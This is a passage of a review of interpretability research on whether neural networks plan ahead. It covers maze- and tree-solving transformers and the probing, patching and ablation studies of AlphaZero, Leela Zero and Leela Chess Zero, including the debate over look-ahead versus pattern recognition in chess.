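Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, looked for such a map at a single position, the marker just before the path. At each layer, they trained a separate linear probe for each side of each square to predict whether there was a wall there. In their best transformer, the probes reconstructed most of the maze from the activations at that marker, and were most accurate at the second of its twelve layers. Probe accuracy exceeded 90% in the models with the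 clearest maps, though the outer walls, which are always present, made this easier. A smaller transformer trained only on mazes without forks had no clear linear map.

A good map did not guarantee a legal path. On 6×6 mazes with forks, the best transformer reached the goal 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths stayed within the corridors, and the rest went through walls. It most often had difficulty with the first real choice of direction, which it got right 86.7% of the time. The map adds little for an observer who already has the maze, since it mostly repeats the input. It might help predict mistakes if the transformer goes through walls that are missing from its map, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not test this.

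They also had no direct evidence that the transformer used the map. The map and the transformer's performance improved most sharply during the same periods of training, which they call "suggestive but incomplete evidence" for a causal role. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested for a causal role directly in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two transformers with about 19 million parameters each, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

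Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of probes. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, without being told which features to look for. In the maze text, a semicolon follows each pair of connected squares, and attention heads in the first layer copy the two squares to that semicolon. The autoencoders found features at the semicolons that represented particular connections. Terry had one feature per connection, whereas Stan combined a connection-specific feature with a general one for semicolons. Spies and colleagues think this combination explains why earlier attempts to edit such maps with linear probes failed.

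They then edited the map. To add a passage, they turned on its feature at every semicolon, and to remove one, they set its feature to zero. An edit counted as a success if the transformer wrote the correct path for the altered maze. Adding passages generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, additions worked in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the failed removals are weak evidence about the map because those mazes contained more connections than Stan's training mazes, and Stan could not solve them even before the edit. Surprisingly, Stan could sometimes use an extra connection added to its activations when it could not handle the same connection in the text.

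These experiments show that the path depends on the map. An observer who knows the edited map can predict the new path, at least when the edit works, but only by solving the altered maze. Neither group identified how the transformer gets from the map to a path, or found that it stored in advance the squares it would visit later.

### A transformer that works backward from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) did find a route, in a transformer that solves a simpler puzzle. Its mazes are trees, branching diagrams in which every node except the root has exactly one parent and no node has more than two children. The transformer receives a list of the edges in a 16-node tree, a goal and the root, and has to write the path from root to goal one node at a time. The goal is always a leaf,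 a node with no children. The transformer has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Take a small tree in which A is the root, with children B and C. B has children D and E, and E has children F and G. The goal is G, so the correct path is A, B, E, G. The hard part is the first step, because nothing about A itself indicates whether G lies below B or below C. Working forward would mean exploring both branches. Working backward involves no choices, since each node has only one parent. The transformer works backward, one level per layer:

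| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position in the edge list, and copies the goal to the last position | G |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in G and copies the parent, E | G, E |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in E and copies the parent, B | G, E, B |

The last position now holds the whole path below A, and the transformer outputs B. It then runs again from B to produce E. Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that climb the tree. In a six-layer transformer, the first layer prepares the edges and the other five can each climb one edge, so this method works for goals up to five edges away.

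To check this account, the researchers took the output of a head in one tree and replaced it with the output of the same head in a different tree. They chose pairs of trees that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head in layer 3, for instance, only passes on the node two edges above the goal, the swap should do no harm. They measured how much of the transformer's performance survived:

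score = (L_swapped − L_random) / (L_original − L_random)

where L is the prediction error and L_random is the error of a model that gives every node the same probability. A score of 1 means that the swap cost nothing. For paths of up to five edges, the scores were close to 1. For longer paths, the account still held for most of what the first four layers did, but failed for the last two.

On longer paths, the transformer uses spare positions in its input, such as commas, as working memory. While the last position traces the path up from the goal, the spare positions trace paths up from other nodes in the tree. Later layers then join these partial paths. For example, if the last position holds B, C, G and a spare position holds A, E, B, they join at B to form A, E, B, C, G. A linear probe recovered the partial paths from the spare positions with an F1 score of 93% after the fourth layer. When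 the researchers replaced the activations there with those from another tree, predictions for paths of up to four edges did not change, but predictions for paths longer than five edges got much worse.

The transformer also has a fallback for when the pieces do not join up. It raises the scores of the current node's children if they have children of their own, because a leaf that is not the goal must be a dead end. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead. This rule of thumb works well on long paths because a 16-node tree with one very long path has few other branches. The distance to the goal determines whether this rule or the network's procedure for working out the route matters.

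Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer has the five-edge limit because it must find the next node in a single pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a construction in which a one-layer transformer finds paths in trees by writing out its intermediate steps. An observer could read those steps in the output, whereas the steps in Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer exist only in its activations.

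This is look-ahead, because the transformer uses nodes further along the path to choose the next one. It shows no sign of search, since it never compares complete candidate routes. The evidence does not quite meet Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan. The swaps show that the transformer needs the stored nodes, but the researchers did not insert a different route and check that the transformer followed it. They also analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves upward, although training had used random orders.

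The transformer's activations at the last position could be used to predict several of its outputs before it produced the first. But a tree has only one correct path, and the transformer nearly always finds it, so a simple program could make the same predictions without the activations. Reading a route from the activations is more useful when an agent has several good options or often makes mistakes. Both are common in Sokoban, where the same boxes can go to different targets in different orders.

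## 2024: evidence that Leela Chess Zero represents future moves

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues presented evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero represents moves it has not yet made and uses them to choose the current one. Earlier researchers had found information in chess and Go networks about what might happen next, but had not looked for the moves of a particular line of play.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero and ladders in Go

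In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether AlphaZero's chess network represents the concepts that human players use. They used ordinary code to compute the value of each concept in positions from 100,000 human games. The concepts ranged from having both bishops to the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. For each concept, they trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 layers, at many points during the network's training. A penalty on large weights made each probe rely on a small share of the layer's 16,384 activations. After 64,000 steps of network training, probes from about the tenth layer onwards explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's score.

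One of the concepts, whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, comes close to look-ahead. The probe for it became more accurate from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "at least a single-move lookahead". Errors in the probe for Stockfish's score also suggest look-ahead. The largest errors included twelve positions that the probe rated much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's score can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search follows exchanges further. AlphaZero's activations seem to reflect the capture already.

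Detecting a mate threat is weaker evidence of look-ahead than finding a planned move. A mate threat is a fact about the present position, and the probe shows only whether one exists, not which move gives mate. McGrath and colleagues also warn that their probes measure correlation. They did not edit the activations to see whether the network's play changed, and they note that such edits could push the network into states unlike those of normal play. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them from puzzles, but it also studied concepts rather than planned moves.

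In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) intervened on Leela Zero, a Go-playing network separate from Leela Chess Zero. Du studied ladders, where the right move depends on what happens many moves later. Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. In a ladder, the attacker chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and each move forces the reply. The chase succeeds if it reaches the edge, but a single defending stone on the path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. Human players read a ladder by following the zigzag in their heads.

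Du made 50 pairs of positions, each with and without a breaker. On average, in log probability, Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the positions without a breaker, patched in activations from the positions with one, and measured

effect = (log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where p is the probability of the ladder move. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%. That is roughly a fall from 39.7% to 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

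Channel 118, however, seems to register a stone in a certain place, about as early as the network's convolutions can carry that information across the board. It does not represent the ladder itself. When Du removed the ladder by moving one stone, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but channel 118 hardly changed. Ladders in the other three directions have their own channels, and the network judges ladders much less well when their starting length is unusual. A network that played the chase out internally would probably not have these limitations. Leela Zero seems to get the result of a long forced sequence from one distant stone without representing the moves in between, so good judgement about the future is not enough to establish that a network looks ahead.

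### Leela's network and its training

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. A community of volunteers shares the work of generating training games, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) describes. For each move of such a game, the engine runs a tree search that evaluates hundreds of positions with the network. The network then learns to predict the result of the search from the starting position alone. The main term in AlphaZero's training loss for moves is

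loss = −Σ π(a) log p(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the search gives to move a, p(a) is the probability that the network gives it, and the sum runs over all moves. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on the architecture of such networks, describes the process as distilling the play of a search-assisted model back into the model. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches that an earlier network had guided, which makes for a similar objective.

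Leela was trained to match the results of a search, whereas the Sokoban agents learned from reward alone. This makes learned look-ahead more likely in Leela, since a network that looked ahead would match the search better. But a network that learned enough patterns would also match it better, even without looking ahead.

The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each (360 in total) and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. For each square, the input gives the piece standing there, if any, and whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent. It also includes 64 yes-or-no values marking which squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so Leela does not have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch. A linear map turns these inputs into 768 activations per square.

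Attention suits chess because rooks, bishops and queens can attack distant squares. In AlphaZero's convolutional network, information about a bishop needs several layers to cross the board, while an attention head can connect any two squares in one step. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a newer Leela transformer playing without search is 270 Elo points stronger than the project's best convolutional network. At that gap, the stronger side should score about 83% of the points. One component of Leela's attention, called smolgen, adjusts the attention scores using a small network that takes the whole board as input. Smolgen would make it hard to explain why a head attends to particular squares, so Jenner and colleagues study the resulting attention weights without trying to explain how they arise.

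The last stage computes a score for each move from the final activations at two squares:

logit(s → t) = a_s · b_t

Here s is the source square and t is the target square. Two small networks turn the final activations at those squares into the lists a_s and b_t, each with 768 numbers. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Leela then excludes illegal moves and uses softmax to turn the remaining scores into probabilities.

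Before their experiments, Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the game's history. The original network takes in the last eight positions, including the current one, so a researcher who altered a position for patching would also have to invent a history that led to it. Leaving the history blank usually made little difference, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. The adjusted network was as strong as the original, both on puzzles and in games between the two.

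### Selecting hard puzzles and subtle changes

Leela may not need look-ahead in most positions, just as a human player often recaptures a piece without calculating anything. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where a shallow rule would fail. They began with 900,000 tactics puzzles from Lichess, in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. Each puzzle comes with a principal variation of at least three moves. They then used a second, much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, to help select puzzles that met three conditions:

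- The weak network gives every one of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gives every one of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

The first condition makes the puzzles hard, and the second ensures that Leela solves them. The third keeps only puzzles in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. If the opponent had two good replies, the 3rd move would depend on which one they chose, so there would be no single move to look for.

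About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at puzzles and did not tune them to the results of their experiments. However, they decided to filter by difficulty after trying ordinary tactics puzzles, where the effects were noisy and often small. The results became cleaner as soon as they discarded the puzzles that the weak network could solve. Filtering is a reasonable way to find out whether Leela ever looks ahead, but the size of the effects cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

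The filters also changed the mix of tactics. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, compared with 47% in the original set. These are mostly sacrifices, in which the player offers a piece and the opponent takes it.

Activation patching also needs a corrupted version of each puzzle. The researchers looked for changes that would strongly affect Leela's output but barely affect that of the weak network, which relies on simpler heuristics. They generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a non-pawn piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% and lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also discarded candidates that made the position much better for the player, since these usually created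 a more attractive move, such as taking a queen. From the rest, they chose the candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least.

In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, a pawn takes it and a rook gives mate on h4. The corrupted version differs at h6, which lies between h4 and the black king in the corner, so a piece there would block the rook's check.

### Patching the square where the 3rd move lands

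For the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time and recorded how far the log odds of the correct move fell. In the example puzzle, patching h6 reduced them the most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers.

The importance of h6 and g6 follows from the set-up. At the start, h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ, and at the end Leela computes the score of the knight move partly from the activations at g6. Nothing in the architecture gives h4 a special role. White's rook is still on d4, and h4 is empty in both versions of the puzzle. If the activations at h4 differ between the two runs, the difference must come from other squares through attention. For h4 to be important, that difference must also affect the score of a knight move that neither starts nor ends there.

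The same pattern held across the 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the 3rd move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Among the 61 squares other than this one, the 1st move's target square and the corrupted square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55. This comparison is demanding because it picks the most damaging of the 61 squares separately for each puzzle, while the principal variation fixes the 3rd move's target square in advance.

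The result shows that information at the landing square of a future move affects the present move, but not what that information is. The activations at h4 might represent that the rook will move there next, or only that a rook there would give an unblockable check. A reader of the researchers' blog post objected that a network that recognised the whole tactic as a familiar pattern would also need information about h4.

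### Attention heads that connect present and future moves

If Leela uses information stored at h4 to choose a move to g6, some component has to carry that information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues looked for it by patching the output of each of the 360 attention heads separately. The twelfth head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

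This head often takes information from the 3rd move's target square and adds it to the activations at the 1st move's target square, which the researchers describe as moving information "backward in time". In 29.8% of puzzles, the attention weight for this connection was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. The timing fits the first experiment, in which the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the 1st move's target square matters more after layer 12.

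The researchers then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is striking because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights per position. In most puzzles, however, the drop was below 1.5, so Leela probably either gets the same information in other ways or does not always need it.

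A different group of heads seems to compute the consequences of a future move. Many of Leela's heads attend between squares linked by a particular piece's moves. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. The researchers inspected attention weights in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They guessed that if the 3rd move puts a rook on some square, Leela uses rook heads to determine what a rook there would attack.

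To test this, they blocked information leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. They left open the connection to that piece's source square so that the network could still represent the 3rd move. They used only puzzles with a principal variation longer than three moves, where there are still later moves to work out. This excludes the g6 puzzle, which ends in mate on the 3rd move.

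In 60% of the puzzles, this ablation lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Applying it to the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking information from a random square in the matching heads. The effect therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece. This ablation affected far more puzzles than the one in L12H12, and its effect is harder to explain by the general importance of a square. The evidence is not conclusive, because piece-movement heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as registering which squares a piece currently attacks. The researchers identified the heads by eye and did not try to separate these functions.

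### A probe for the 3rd move

Patching and ablation show that the 3rd move's target square matters, but an observer has to know the principal variation first to find that square. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find it from the activations. They based its design on L12H12. An attention head scores a pair of squares by multiplying the activations at each square by a learned matrix and comparing the results, and the probe does the same:

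P(t₃ = y) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

In this formula, t₃ is the 3rd move's target square and y is a candidate for it. The vectors h_y and h_t₁ contain the activations at that candidate and at the 1st move's target square. The observer can get the 1st move's target square from Leela's output. The learned matrices U and V each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The constant c is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out in the softmax. The probe is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either square's activations when the other's are held fixed.

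In the example, the probe compares the activations at g6 with those at each of the 64 squares. If the probe works, it gives h4 the highest score.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. This control is important because U and V together contain about 49,000 parameters, compared with 160 in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probe.

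The 92% is the accuracy for predicting the square where the piece lands, although the paper sometimes describes it as the accuracy for predicting the move. A second probe of the same form predicts the source square from the target square. The figure also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and in which the reply is nearly forced, so it is not an estimate of how well anyone could predict Leela's moves in an ordinary game.

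Jenner considers the probe the least secure of the three results on its own. In the podcast episode *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), he told Filan that with only the probe he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism. The probe is clearly about future moves but shows only a correlation. The interventions provide causal evidence, which takes some interpretation to connect with look-ahead. The two kinds of evidence support each other because they concern the same squares.

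Jenner and colleagues could not combine the probing and intervention evidence in a single experiment. Subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often made it play worse, but so did other changes of a similar size. The researchers could damage Leela's use of the future move, but they had no case in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different, sensible move. The evidence therefore falls short of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan.

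### Where the effects are weak or missing

Patching the squares of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, although a network that looks ahead along a line of play should need that move as well as its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since they selected puzzles for obvious replies. Alternatively, patching may be unable to detect it. If a patch erased the fact that a pawn can capture the knight on g6, the knight move would look no worse, so the log odds would not fall. The second explanation is plausible, but it leaves no direct evidence that the look-ahead includes the opponent's move. Leela also seems to store little about future moves at their source squares, and the researchers do not know why.

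The 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares in only 17% of the puzzles, about 3,800. These puzzles make it possible to check whether the results attributed to the 1st move's square really belong to the 2nd move's square. In them, the 2nd move's square had no special importance under patching. Blocking the flow of information from the 3rd move's square to the 2nd move's square in L12H12 had even less effect than blocking the flow to the 1st move's square.

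More seriously, all the main effects were weaker in these puzzles, and for L12H12 the comparison reversed. Zeroing the single weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares did less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The head mattered much less overall, but those other weights mattered more than in the full set of puzzles, so the head may function differently when there is no recapture on the same square.

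The explanation that L12H12 carries information from future moves therefore holds mainly for sacrifices. The finding that Leela sometimes looks ahead is still supported, because the results from patching, the piece-movement heads and the probe were qualitatively similar in both groups of puzzles. However, the difference in L12H12's role suggests that Leela has several specialised mechanisms and that this head is not part of a general procedure for every tactic.

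The effect also varied a lot around these averages. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed essentially no effect even after all the filtering. He had looked at some of them and could usually find a reason, but he accepted that these explanations might not convince a reader. Where there was an effect, it was often large, with the probability of the best move dropping from 50% or 60% to 10% or less.

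Jenner and colleagues found similar results when they measured the effect on the log odds of winning, using Leela's other output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. This suggests that the interventions do not just disturb the final step of choosing a move. The two outputs share all 15 layers and differ only in the small networks that follow, so the second result is not independent confirmation of the first.

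### One line of play or several

Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead but not search because all three experiments concern a single line, the principal variation. A network could examine one promising line and, if that line failed, fall back on a safe move it had not examined.

Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, and he described one informal test to Filan. The researchers set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves started a winning attack. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, the evaluation dropped by more than the separate effects would suggest, as if the network had been computing "this move wins or that move wins". This is the only test that involves alternatives, but it covered only a handful of positions. The researchers had no easy way to find many more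 such puzzles, and they never turned the test into a full experiment.

The results also don't establish the order in which Leela works. It might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's mate on h4, and look for a present move that makes it possible. Or it might start from each candidate move and evaluate the best continuation. Brinkmann and colleagues could tell that their small transformer worked backward from the goal because they had traced what each layer did, but Jenner and colleagues have no such description of Leela. They list this first among the limitations of their work, which also include the focus on a single line, the selection of unusually complex positions and the possibility that chess favours look-ahead more than other tasks do.

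It is also unclear how much of Leela's ordinary play depends on look-ahead. In comments on the blog post he wrote with colleagues, Jenner said that the mechanisms appeared to be much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions that add up over a game. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that some look-ahead always goes on, because it would be hard for a network to switch off the relevant parts completely. In many positions, simpler rules would be enough to choose the move, so ablating the look-ahead would not change Leela's choice.

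## 2024 and 2025: look-ahead or pattern recognition in chess

A chess player who writes on LessWrong as p.b. objected to Jenner and colleagues' blog post, arguing that their methods could not, even in principle, tell look-ahead from pattern recognition. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then mates with a rook on h4, a network might simply have learned that the knight move is often good when Black's king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Early in training, the network would also recommend the move in positions where it fails. Later it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

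A network that had learned a "multi-move pattern" could also produce all three lines of evidence. Patching h4 would hurt its performance, some attention head would have to carry the information to g6, and a probe might well find the rook's landing square. According to p.b., the two explanations differ in how the network gets the information. Look-ahead is a general procedure that steps through the moves the network would predict and evaluates the final position, so it should work on combinations that never came up in training. A pattern has to be learned from examples, so the network would be unable to find a tactic that was missing from its training data.

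Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between look-ahead and pattern recognition. A network that has learned from one example that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4 might apply this only to h4, to the whole h-file, to every rook mate, or even to a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle and noted that the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in many different positions. But p.b. still considered all of these steps pattern recognition, however broad the pattern, and wrote that human players also recognise whole combinations at a glance, while calculating is a separate activity that takes effort.

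### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published an experiment that used Leela's other output, its estimate of the chances of a win, draw or loss. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, its estimate of White's chances should be high. If it chooses the move because the position resembles others where such moves worked, the estimate could be moderate or low.

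The test positions were chess compositions, which people invent as puzzles instead of taking them from games. They look unlike Leela's training positions and are usually hard to guess. From the website of the German problem-chess association Schwalbe, p.b. collected 193,704 of them, removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish. That left 54,424 problems in which White moves and wins. In many of these, White is winning anyway and the difficulty is to find the fastest mate, which Leela never trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. (Problem composers count only White's moves, so a mate in four takes seven moves by both players together.)

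Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the problems, which is far better than guessing. It found the first moves of deeper mates more often than those of shorter ones, whereas humans and search programs do better on shorter mates. According to p.b., this is likely because composers who have only a few moves to work with put more of the surprise into the first one.

The estimated chance of winning was about 40% on the mates that Leela solved, whatever their depth, and about 30% on those it missed. This small difference may come from the positions themselves. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the average estimate fell to almost zero, although White was winning in every problem and Leela had chosen the winning move.

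From this, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. The results could still fit a mixture in which Leela solves puzzles mostly by pattern recognition, with occasional help from look-ahead.

### What the win estimates can show

Jenner thought the problems were too hard for the purpose. He guessed that Leela often gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who hasn't understood why it wins. If so, a low estimate would be expected, and it would be weak evidence about positions where Leela does find the tactic. His own group had used a weaker network to filter out lucky first moves. The critic had also considered such a filter, but worried about the opposite objection, that the test consisted of problems chosen because networks are bad at them.

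A later measurement gives Jenner some support. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied his group's selection criteria to the original Leela network and recorded its estimated chance of winning on the 23,601 puzzles it solved. The estimate averaged 63.0%, compared with 21.6% on puzzles where the solution ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The estimate therefore differs much more between success and failure on difficult positions from real games than it did on p.b.'s compositions. This comparison has its own confound, since the two groups contain different puzzles.

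The same measurement also shows that Leela may have seen the win even when its estimate is moderate. Leela learns to make this estimate from the results of games, so it reflects all the moves that might be played, including bad ones. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the estimates for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the probability that Leela gives to the move. On solved puzzles this average was 70.4%, fairly close to the direct estimate of 63.0%. After the correct move alone, the estimate was 88.6%. If Leela gives the winning move a probability of 40% and divides the rest among losing moves, an estimate of around 40% is consistent with a correct evaluation of the winning line. p.b. counted a problem as solved whenever the first move was right, so some of the solved mates may have been like this.

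That explanation does not work for the positions where White had far less material. If Leela's first choice led to a position it evaluated as winning, the estimate should have been well above zero. Leela almost certainly found the move in those problems without working out the mate, and Jenner and p.b. agree on this.

Jenner and the critic agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, though he did not think such unusual positions ruled out a larger one. The critic expected a network that had really learned an algorithm to pass a turning point in training, after which it could discard much of its stored knowledge, as happens in some small networks trained on toy tasks. Jenner said he too would probably place Leela before that point, with most of its parameters storing knowledge and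 patterns.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about which question to ask. Jenner asks whether Leela looks ahead at all, in his sense of the term, while p.b. asks whether that look-ahead gives reliable answers in positions unlike any seen before, as calculation does for a human player. Leela could look ahead in Jenner's sense and still fail p.b.'s test.

### Puzzles sorted by where the pieces land

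If Leela had a general procedure for looking ahead, it should work in much the same way for every tactic and use the same mechanism for nearer and more distant moves. Cruz (2025) tested both predictions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using most of Jenner and colleagues' methods and the version of Leela they had adjusted.

Cruz sorted the puzzles with a code that numbers the landing squares in order of first use. In the g6 puzzle, the knight lands on g6 (square 1), the pawn captures it there (1 again) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the code is 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the code is 123. The code 11223 describes a longer line, typically with two sacrifices. The player moves to one square and the opponent captures there, the same happens on a second square, and the player then moves to a third.

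Cruz went beyond the 3rd move and found that patching the landing square of the 5th also lowers the odds of the correct 1st move in most groups of puzzles, by an amount that depends on the code. The last three landing squares mattered most, and the order was the same for the 3rd and 5th moves:

| Last three landing squares | Example ending at the 3rd move | Example ending at the 5th move | Effect of patching the last square |
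|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures on the player's square, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All different | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures on the square the opponent just moved to | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

Cruz assembled another 2,200 puzzles, with looser difficulty criteria, to test the 7th move, which is the player's fourth turn. The effects were small, and the order held only partly. In group 1123456, a probe for the 7th move's landing square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz concluded that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

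This limit helps explain p.b.'s results. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players', so Leela probably cannot represent the whole line. Yet p.b. found that it chose the first moves of deep mates more often than those of short ones, so it must find many of those first moves in some other way.

The role of the opponent's replies is still unclear. Patching a separate landing square for the 2nd or 4th move had no significant effect in any group. Probes could still predict both squares with high accuracy, though they were less accurate for the 4th move than for the player's own 5th move, so Leela does hold information about the replies. This partly fills a gap in Jenner and colleagues' evidence, but the probe results are only correlational.

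### Several heads for different tactics

L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's, does something similar for later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of the 3rd and 1st moves. It responds most when the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere, whether on moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5. When a line contains this sequence twice, the later one often takes precedence. There are also traces of the same behaviour for the 7th move.

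That regularity is hard to explain if Leela stores each combination separately. Leela seems to have learned something about the sequence "sacrifice, capture, follow-up" that it can apply at more than one depth. But the rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but it carries information from the 3rd instead. In 12344 puzzles, it should carry at least some information from the 3rd, but it appears to do something else entirely.

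The head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, matters more in positions without a mate, mainly in longer lines that begin with a capture on the player's square. When the 5th move returns to that square, Leela relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. A third head, L13H3, has a smaller effect. Patching had also shown an effect for L11H10 and L11H13 in certain groups, but cutting their connections between the relevant squares did very little.

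Sandmann and colleagues repeated these ablations on puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer and then gets wrong. L12H17 and L13H3 behaved much like L12H12, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect, which matches Cruz's ablations. The heads also partly compensate for each other. In 2,068 of these puzzles, look-ahead was detectable and the correct move was still the top choice one layer before the output. Cutting L12H12's connection from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, and cutting the same connection in L13H3 as well raised this to 44.4%. Cutting each head's strongest other connection instead displaced it in only 7.5%. Experiments on a single head therefore understate how much Leela depends on the information these connections carry.

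Cruz's results are closest to the middle of Jenner's range, with several mechanisms that are each fairly general within one type of tactic. The network has separate heads for mating attacks and other tactics, and its mechanisms depend on whether the opponent captures on a particular square, which would not be true of a textbook look-ahead procedure. However, it also reuses a head at different depths, which a collection of memorised combinations would not do. Cruz describes the mechanisms as "general pattern-matching mechanisms", which p.b. could accept and still keep the objection. The paper also states that its methods cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

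### Positions with two good lines

To test for search, Cruz looked for positions where Leela's move probabilities are split between two lines. Each of two first moves had to have a probability of at least 30%, and after either one, one reply and then one follow-up had to have a probability of at least 70% each. The four squares where the player's pieces land had to be different, and the main line could not end in mate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Cruz plots patching results for four groups, which contain 267 puzzles in total and between 36 and 111 each.

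If the lines are called A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. Disrupting a later step in B, by patching the landing square of its third move, often had the same effect. When both lines contained a capture on the player's square, L12H12 carried information backward within each line, with little exchange between them.

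This is much better evidence that Leela represents several lines than the informal test Jenner had described to Filan, but it does not show that Leela compares them in any elaborate way. The experiment shows that each first move's score depends on its own follow-up. Because the move probabilities must add up to one, lowering the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's, so the comparison could happen entirely in the final softmax.

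Whether that counts as search depends on what the scores represent. Leela meets part of Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, since it has at least parts of several plans and selects among them. But the evidence doesn't show that each score reflects an evaluation of where the line leads, because two pattern detectors working side by side, each checking whether its own combination is available, would respond to patching in the same way.

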